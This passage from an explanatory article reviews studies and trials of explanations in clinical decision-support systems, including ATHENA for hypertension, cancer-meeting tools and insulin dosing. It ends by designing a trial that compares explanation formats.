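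A pilot study outside medicine gives the idea some support. *Dissenting Explanations* uses two models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular cases. People judging whether reviews were deceptive relied less on wrong predictions when they also saw an explanation from a model that disagreed, and their overall accuracy did not fall. This has an advantage over always arguing both sides, because the dissent appears only when the models actually disagree.

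A system could also show opposing explanations only when they are most needed. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users received an explanation against the AI's answer only when they rated their trust in it above 8 out of 10. This reduced over-reliance and improved decisions in almost all the settings tested. A clinician would probably not rate her trust before every prescription, though, so a hospital would need another signal, such as how quickly she accepts the system's advice.

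None of these tests involved choosing a treatment, though the idea may suit that task best. If one explanation supports a fracture and the other supports its absence, at least one must lead to a wrong conclusion, but explanations for two drugs can both be right. Gliclazide may lower the invented patient's glucose more while the SGLT2 inhibitor keeps him out of hospital, and hearing both cases would help his clinician discuss the choice with him. But a system that always presented a case for both drugs would be misleading if one of them was dangerous for him, as the SGLT2 inhibitor would be after a genuine episode of ketoacidosis.

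### A failed format or a poor example of it?

A disappointing result counts against an explanation format only if the researchers tested a good version of it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), for example, compares counterfactual explanations that give a single value at which the prediction would change with ones that give a range. Only the ranges significantly increased how much people relied on the AI, and this effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features. More reliance is not always better, but researchers who had tested only single values might have concluded that counterfactuals don't affect reliance.

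Vague content is the easiest fault to recognise. In the seizure study, fixed templates produced the same kinds of sentence for clear and doubtful cases. Applied to the diabetes case, the exclusion template might give "Because he has heart failure, gliclazide can most likely be ruled out". This would be wrong as well as vague, because heart failure is a reason to prefer the SGLT2 inhibitor but does not exclude gliclazide. Usually, the less suitable treatment is still an option. If clinicians still ignored a contrast that gave the advantages of both drugs, that would be stronger evidence against the format.

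A test can also fail because it uses the wrong foil. The seizure specialists mostly had no rival diagnosis in mind, and the radiologists' list was not tailored to what each radiologist suspected. In the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people seemed to learn more from a predicted foil than from a random one, although the evidence was weak. A fair test would first record clinicians' plans, then select cases where they disagree with the system, including some where the clinician is right, and compare the two treatments directly.

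Feature attributions, counterfactuals and arguments can all be presented with or without a note on how often the system is right about similar patients. The seizure specialists gave the lack of such a note as a reason for not using the arguments, and the practitioners in the prescription study wanted to know about the model's data. Adding reliability information might not help, though, since it made no clear difference to the GPs in Pálfi and colleagues' study. A note about the particular case, such as a warning that the system has data on few patients like this one, might help more, because it would give the clinician a reason to treat this recommendation differently from the last.

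Other drawbacks would remain even in a well-made example. A counterfactual added to a feature attribution takes longer to read than the attribution alone, and opposing explanations require the clinician to weigh two cases instead of one. If a well-chosen contrast with specific content and a clear statement of reliability still took longer without improving decisions, it would be reasonable to blame the format.

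## What is known from use in real care?

Clinicians have used explained recommendations to treat patients for more than twenty years. Most trials compare the whole system with a plain reminder or with ordinary care. If prescribing improves, the cause could be the recommendation, the explanation or just the prompt to think about the problem. To separate these causes, a trial has to vary the explanation and keep everything else the same.

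### ATHENA: a drug recommendation laid out as an argument

ATHENA is a decision-support system for high blood pressure, developed by Stanford researchers and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans. It applies guideline rules to a patient's record and recommends, for example, adding a particular drug. In *Medical Arguments in an Automated Health Care System*, Shankar, Tu and Musen describe how they designed its explanations. They first surveyed 58 primary care professionals at a workshop on guidelines. Most wanted to see at least the rules behind a recommendation. Nearly half also wanted the relevant parts of the guideline, and a third wanted the rules, the guideline and references to the medical literature.

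They organised this material using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which divides arguments into six parts. Their example is a patient with diabetes, a previous heart attack and isolated systolic hypertension, meaning that only the upper blood pressure number is high.

| Part of the argument | Content for this patient |
|---|---|
| Claim | Add a thiazide diuretic |
| Data | Isolated systolic hypertension, diabetes, a past heart attack |
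| Warrant (why the data support the claim) | The first condition is a "compelling" indication for the drug, the other two are "relative" ones |
| Backing (why the warrant holds) | The guideline passage and the medical literature |
| Qualifier | How strong the recommendation is |
| Rebuttal | The claim fails if the program made a wrong assumption about missing data |

The clinician sees the patient data and the indications first. She can then click through to a short summary, the guideline passage and finally the abstract of a research article.

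The rebuttal would be the most useful part of the argument in the invented diabetes case. If the program had found no record of ketoacidosis and assumed that the man had never had it, his clinician could see the assumption and correct it. But the argument as a whole supports one drug without comparing it with another.

Shankar and colleagues showed 20 Stanford doctors in specialist or residency training the recommendations with and without explanations. Most thought that being able to see several levels of detail increased their confidence in the recommendations. The researchers collected the doctors' opinions, not their decisions, so the pilot can't show whether the extra confidence was justified.

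For the evaluation in clinics, the researchers considered logging how often clinicians opened the explanations and correlating this with what they prescribed. Such a correlation would be hard to interpret because clinicians may open an explanation mainly when they doubt the recommendation. Those who read it could then follow the advice less often than others, even if reading it made them more willing to follow it.

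### What the ATHENA trials measured

The main trial ran for 15 months at three VA medical centres. *Impact of the ATHENA Decision Support System for Hypertension Management* (Goldstein, Martins and colleagues, 2005) reports that primary care clinicians were randomly assigned to ATHENA or to a simple pop-up reminder about hypertension. Clinicians who shared patients were assigned together, making 47 ATHENA groups and 44 control groups. ATHENA's window opened with the patient's record on the day of a scheduled visit, according to the trial's registry entry, *Guidelines for Drug Therapy of Hypertension* (US Department of Veterans Affairs). It showed drug recommendations, evidence for the main ones, and a chart of past drugs and blood pressures.

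When a patient's blood pressure was first above target, control clinicians intensified treatment at 26% of visits. The odds were 1.26 times as high with ATHENA (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.57), so clinicians using it intensified treatment at roughly 31% of visits, or one more visit in about every 21. Average systolic pressure over the trial was 138 mmHg with ATHENA and 139 mmHg without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

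Such a small effect on prescribing could hardly have lowered average blood pressure more. Even if each extra treatment change lowered a patient's systolic pressure by 10 mmHg, five extra changes per 100 patients would lower the average by only 0.5 mmHg. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that patients may have had too few visits, a little over three each in 15 months. The trial did not test the effect of explanation separately, because clinicians in the ATHENA groups got both recommendations and evidence, while control clinicians got neither.

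Another VA trial, *Patient Education and Provider Decision Support to Control Blood Pressure*, has the same limitation. Seventeen primary care providers received computer-generated treatment advice and 15 received a reminder, and the trial followed 588 patients for two years. Blood pressure control did not improve significantly more in any intervention group than in the reminder group.

A later ATHENA trial, the VA Office of Research and Development's *VISN Collaborative for Improving Hypertension Management With ATHENA-HTN*, came slightly closer to separating the effect of explanations from that of recommendations. In it, 103 clinicians received either ATHENA and a link to the guidelines or the link alone, so both groups had access to the evidence. But the researchers sent the link only once, and it led to whole guidelines rather than a passage about the patient. A difference between the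 groups would therefore still combine the effects of a tailored recommendation and a tailored explanation.

### Disagreements about the patient, not the guideline

Clinicians in the main ATHENA trial could type their reasons for not following the advice. *Identifying Barriers to Hypertension Guideline Adherence Using Clinician Feedback* analyses comments from 46 of these clinicians on 368 visits. They commonly wrote that the recorded blood pressure was not typical for the patient, that hypertension was not the priority for that visit, or that the patient was not taking the drugs already prescribed.

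The clinicians raising these objections were disputing the facts about the patient or deciding to deal with something else first, so a better explanation of why the guideline favours a thiazide would not have answered them. The 368 visits are a small and self-selected sample, but they suggest that in daily practice the data part of an explanation may matter more than the warrant. According to the analysis, automatic quality checks may also count many appropriate decisions as departures from the guideline, because the record lacks the information that justified them.

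Some of the information was missing because the original program worked out its recommendations the night before the visit, before that day's blood pressure was measured. This let the window open quickly. The developers later added automatic updates, but these worked only if staff entered the new reading in time. In a written-case experiment, all participants see the advice when they make the decision, along with the data it was based on, but in a clinic the doctor may have taken a new reading and agreed a plan with the patient before she looks at the screen. An explanation that arrives then would need to be about something important, because it reopens a conversation she thought she had finished.

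### Advice for a room full of specialists

In Britain, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists meet regularly to discuss cancer patients. *Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings* (Patkar, Acosta and colleagues, 2012) describes a system for breast-cancer meetings called MATE (Multidisciplinary meeting Assistant and Treatment sElector). MATE generates recommendations for each patient from data that include diagnostic markers and pathology results, according to the review *Optimising the quality of multidisciplinary team meetings*. It also links its recommendations to the evidence for them, as Patkar's team explained in *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* (2011).

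MATE was meant to bring the meetings' decisions closer to evidence-based guidance. This is a sensible aim for an overburdened meeting, but compliance can rise simply because the guideline's treatment is on the screen, whether or not anyone reads the arguments for it.

OncoDoc2 is a French decision-support system that applies a local breast-cancer guideline. The share of decisions that complied with the guideline rose from 79% to 93% after the team at the Tenon hospital began using the system routinely. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed, and it did not test different ways of explaining the recommendations. *Which breast cancer decisions remain non-compliant with guidelines* covers 1,624 decisions made between 2007 and 2009 with OncoDoc2 in routine use, of which 8.3% still departed from the guideline. This figure doesn't show how often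 the team overlooked the recommendation and how often it knew something the guideline did not cover.

Clinicians have little time to read a computer's advice during team meetings. Gandamihardja, Soukup and colleagues observed ten British breast-cancer meetings that dealt with 346 patients, or about 35 per meeting (*Analysing Breast Cancer Multidisciplinary Patient Management*, 2018). If a meeting lasted two hours, each patient would get about three and a half minutes, including any time spent on the computer's advice.

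The foil for a contrastive explanation is also harder to choose for a team. The surgeon may want to operate first while the oncologist favours starting with drugs, and comparing the recommendation with only one of these plans leaves the other person's question unanswered. An argument graph might suit a meeting better because each specialist could add or attack an argument from their own field. None of the formats helps if the team lacks the facts, so *Clinical decision trees support systematic evaluation of multidisciplinary team recommendations* (Hendriks, Verbeek and colleagues, 2020) studied whether the data that guideline decisions require were available at breast-cancer meetings.

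### Did systems that gave reasons succeed more often?

Trials that don't vary the explanation can still be compared with one another. Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, searched for randomised trials up to 2003 and looked for features that successful systems had in common. According to a summary from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, these features included justifying the advice with reasoning and justifying it with research evidence.

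Neither was among the four features that independently predicted success. *Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines* reports that these were automatic delivery, advice at the time and place of the decision, a concrete recommendation, and generation by computer. It adds that ATHENA's designers had built it to provide all four.

This is weak evidence against explanations. Developers may take more trouble to justify advice that clinicians are likely to dispute, in which case systems that give reasons would succeed less often even if the reasons helped. More trials do not remove this problem. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov and colleagues, 2013) used a database of 162 randomised trials, but it still compared systems that differed in much more than one feature. The analyses also measure whether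 a system improved care overall, not whether clinicians rejected its mistakes.

Kawamoto and colleagues did find direct experimental support for three other features: regular feedback on performance, sharing the recommendations with patients, and asking clinicians to document why they did not follow a recommendation. With the last feature, the clinician does the explaining. This may work because clinicians have to consider whether their reasons are good, or because typing a reason is more trouble than accepting the advice, in which case they will accept more bad advice too.

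Newer systems often combine several of these features. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* summarises a trial of an alert about patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The clinician could prescribe an anticoagulant, open the guidelines, or decline and give a reason. Within 48 hours, 15.4% of patients in the alert group had a new prescription, compared with 7.7% under usual care, and most of the gap remained after 90 days (17.2% against 9.9%). This is a large effect, but the comparison was again with no alert.

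### Two recent systems in hospitals

The insulin-dosing system whose laboratory results appeared earlier has been in use at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai since December 2022. The clinician sees the patient's test results and three days of glucose readings and insulin doses, and clicks to get the recommended dose. Clicking "Expand explanation" then shows the ten items that contributed most to the recommendation. The hospital carries out continuous monitoring, according to He and colleagues, but they give no figures on how often clinicians open the explanation, how often they change the dose, or what happens to patients' glucose. Routine use shows that a hospital can run such a system, but the only published comparison of its recommendations with and without explanations used eight clinicians and written cases.

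*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AICare on past cases rather than in live care, although its full title includes "real-world". AICare predicts the risk of death for dialysis patients and the risk of preterm birth in multiple pregnancies. It charts the risk over time and lists the factors behind it, and a language model writes a summary with advice. The developers have installed AICare in the participating hospitals, but the study's 16 participants, who included senior physicians, nurses and medical students, used it in a quiet office. Each reviewed ten anonymised cases, five with AICare and five without. They rated each patient's risk on a four-point scale and did not choose a treatment.

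AICare reduced the participants' perceived workload and raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same. The control condition had no predictions, so these effects can't be attributed specifically to the explanations. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and used it to challenge the system's reasoning, while junior clinicians used the display to structure their own analysis.

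### Repeated use and responsibility

An experiment usually lasts an hour or two, but a clinician may use a hospital system every day for years. As with the deterioration warnings in Australian intensive care, clinicians learn when to trust a system more easily if they see results soon. The Zhongshan researchers' main dataset contains 19,591 insulin doses for 1,275 patients, about 15 each, and glucose readings soon show whether a dose was roughly right. A doctor on that ward could get a good sense of the system's reliability in a month and may stop opening the explanations. A clinician treating depression gets much less feedback. *Barriers to implementation of a computerized decision support system for depression* (Trivedi, Daly and colleagues, 2009) describes the introduction of a system in public clinics in Texas, where 15 clinicians had just over 300 visits with 168 patients between them.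 Each clinician had only about 20 visits to learn from, and the drugs may take weeks to work.

Clinicians in practice also bear a responsibility that they don't have when answering written cases. A wrong decision can harm a patient, and the clinician signs the prescription and may have to defend it. Zhu and colleagues cite an argument that clinicians become "liability sinks" if they must answer for errors in a system they cannot inspect. This could make them keep to their own plans, but it could equally make them follow the system, because a decision that matches the recommendation is easier to defend if the patient does badly. An explanation in the record might strengthen either tendency, and written cases are a poor way to find out which.

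### A trial that varies only the explanation

To isolate the effect of a formal explanation, every clinician in a trial should get the same recommendation for the same patient, from a version of the system that stays fixed throughout. Only the explanation would differ. For the man with diabetes and heart failure, four formats could look like this:

| Format | Text under "Add an SGLT2 inhibitor" |
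|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Cited evidence | NICE recommends this drug with metformin for people with type 2 diabetes and heart failure. |
| Contrastive | Compared with gliclazide: better for his heart failure and less risk of hypoglycaemia, but a smaller fall in glucose and more risk of genital infection. |
| Argumentative | For: heart failure. Against: past ketoacidosis would rule it out, but the coded record contains none. |

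All four screens should include the same line about unread documents. Otherwise the argumentative format might perform best only because it alone included a reminder about the scanned letter, and a designer could add that reminder to any format.

The contrastive format compares the system's advice with the clinician's own plan, so the system has to record the plan before it displays the advice. It should record the plan in all four groups, because stating a plan may itself change what clinicians do.

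It is better to randomise clinicians, or whole wards where they decide together, than individual patients. A clinician who had read a contrast between two drugs for one patient would remember it when treating another patient assigned to no explanation. Both approaches are practicable. Goldstein and colleagues kept clinicians who shared patients in one group, and Song, Wang and colleagues (2022) planned a cluster-randomised trial in primary care (*Effectiveness of a clinical decision support system for hypertension management*).

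In a trial of explanations, the main outcome should be the quality of the clinician's final decision. Agreement with the system is easier to count, but measuring it would favor the most persuasive format. Agreement can be the right measure for other purposes. *Feasibility study of a novel mHealth clinical decision support application* set a target of 90% agreement with the application's blood pressure prescriptions in rural Guatemala, because frequent disagreement would have meant too many calls to the supervising physician. To judge decision quality, a panel could review each patient's full record, including anything learned later, and list the acceptable treatments. Panel members should not know the explanation format, the system's recommendation or the clinician's choice.

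Researchers can't ethically plant dangerous advice in live care, so they have to wait for the system's own mistakes. This largely determines the size of the trial. Suppose that without an explanation, clinicians keep a correct plan in 60% of cases where the system is wrong, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 70%. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, they would need about 353 such cases per format if the cases were independent. But decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike, so the number has to be multiplied by

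1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases per clinician and ρ measures how alike they are. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 3.45, which gives about 1,220 cases per format. In the earlier example of 100 decisions with the better system, only the clinician was right in 18. At that rate, 1,220 cases would take about 6,800 decisions, or 25 clinicians making some 270 each. Four formats would need 100 clinicians, close to the 91 groups in the main ATHENA trial, and more to allow for several comparisons. At five such decisions a week, the trial would last about a year. A more accurate system would make fewer mistakes and so require a longer one.

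The trial should also record what happens to patients, but it could not show an effect on rare outcomes. If an explanation led 10 more patients in every 100 to get an SGLT2 inhibitor instead of another drug, it would prevent about 1.4 to 2.8 heart failure admissions per 1,000 patients over three years, taking NICE's figures at face value. To detect a fall from 54 to 52 admissions per 1,000, the trial would need almost 200,000 patients per format, even before allowing for clustering. HbA1c and episodes of hypoglycaemia are more realistic measures, and the trial should monitor ketoacidosis for safety. Starting with a hospital insulin system would be quicker, since glucose responds within hours, although there is less to explain in a choice between 10 and 12 units than in a choice between two drugs.

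Clinicians should be free to ignore the explanation, and the researchers should log who opens it. The main analysis must still compare everyone assigned to each format, because comparing clinicians by whether they opened the explanation would be hard to interpret, as the correlation considered for ATHENA would have been. The plans clinicians entered before seeing any advice would also show whether one format had taught them to choose better unaided.

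Hospitals change over the course of a year, however. In the later ATHENA trial, one of the five medical centres installed the software but did not take part in the intervention. The developers also had to write new code after a change to a centre's computers. The intervention lasted six to eight months instead of the planned twelve, so a trial that depends on a full year of decisions should recruit more sites than it needs.
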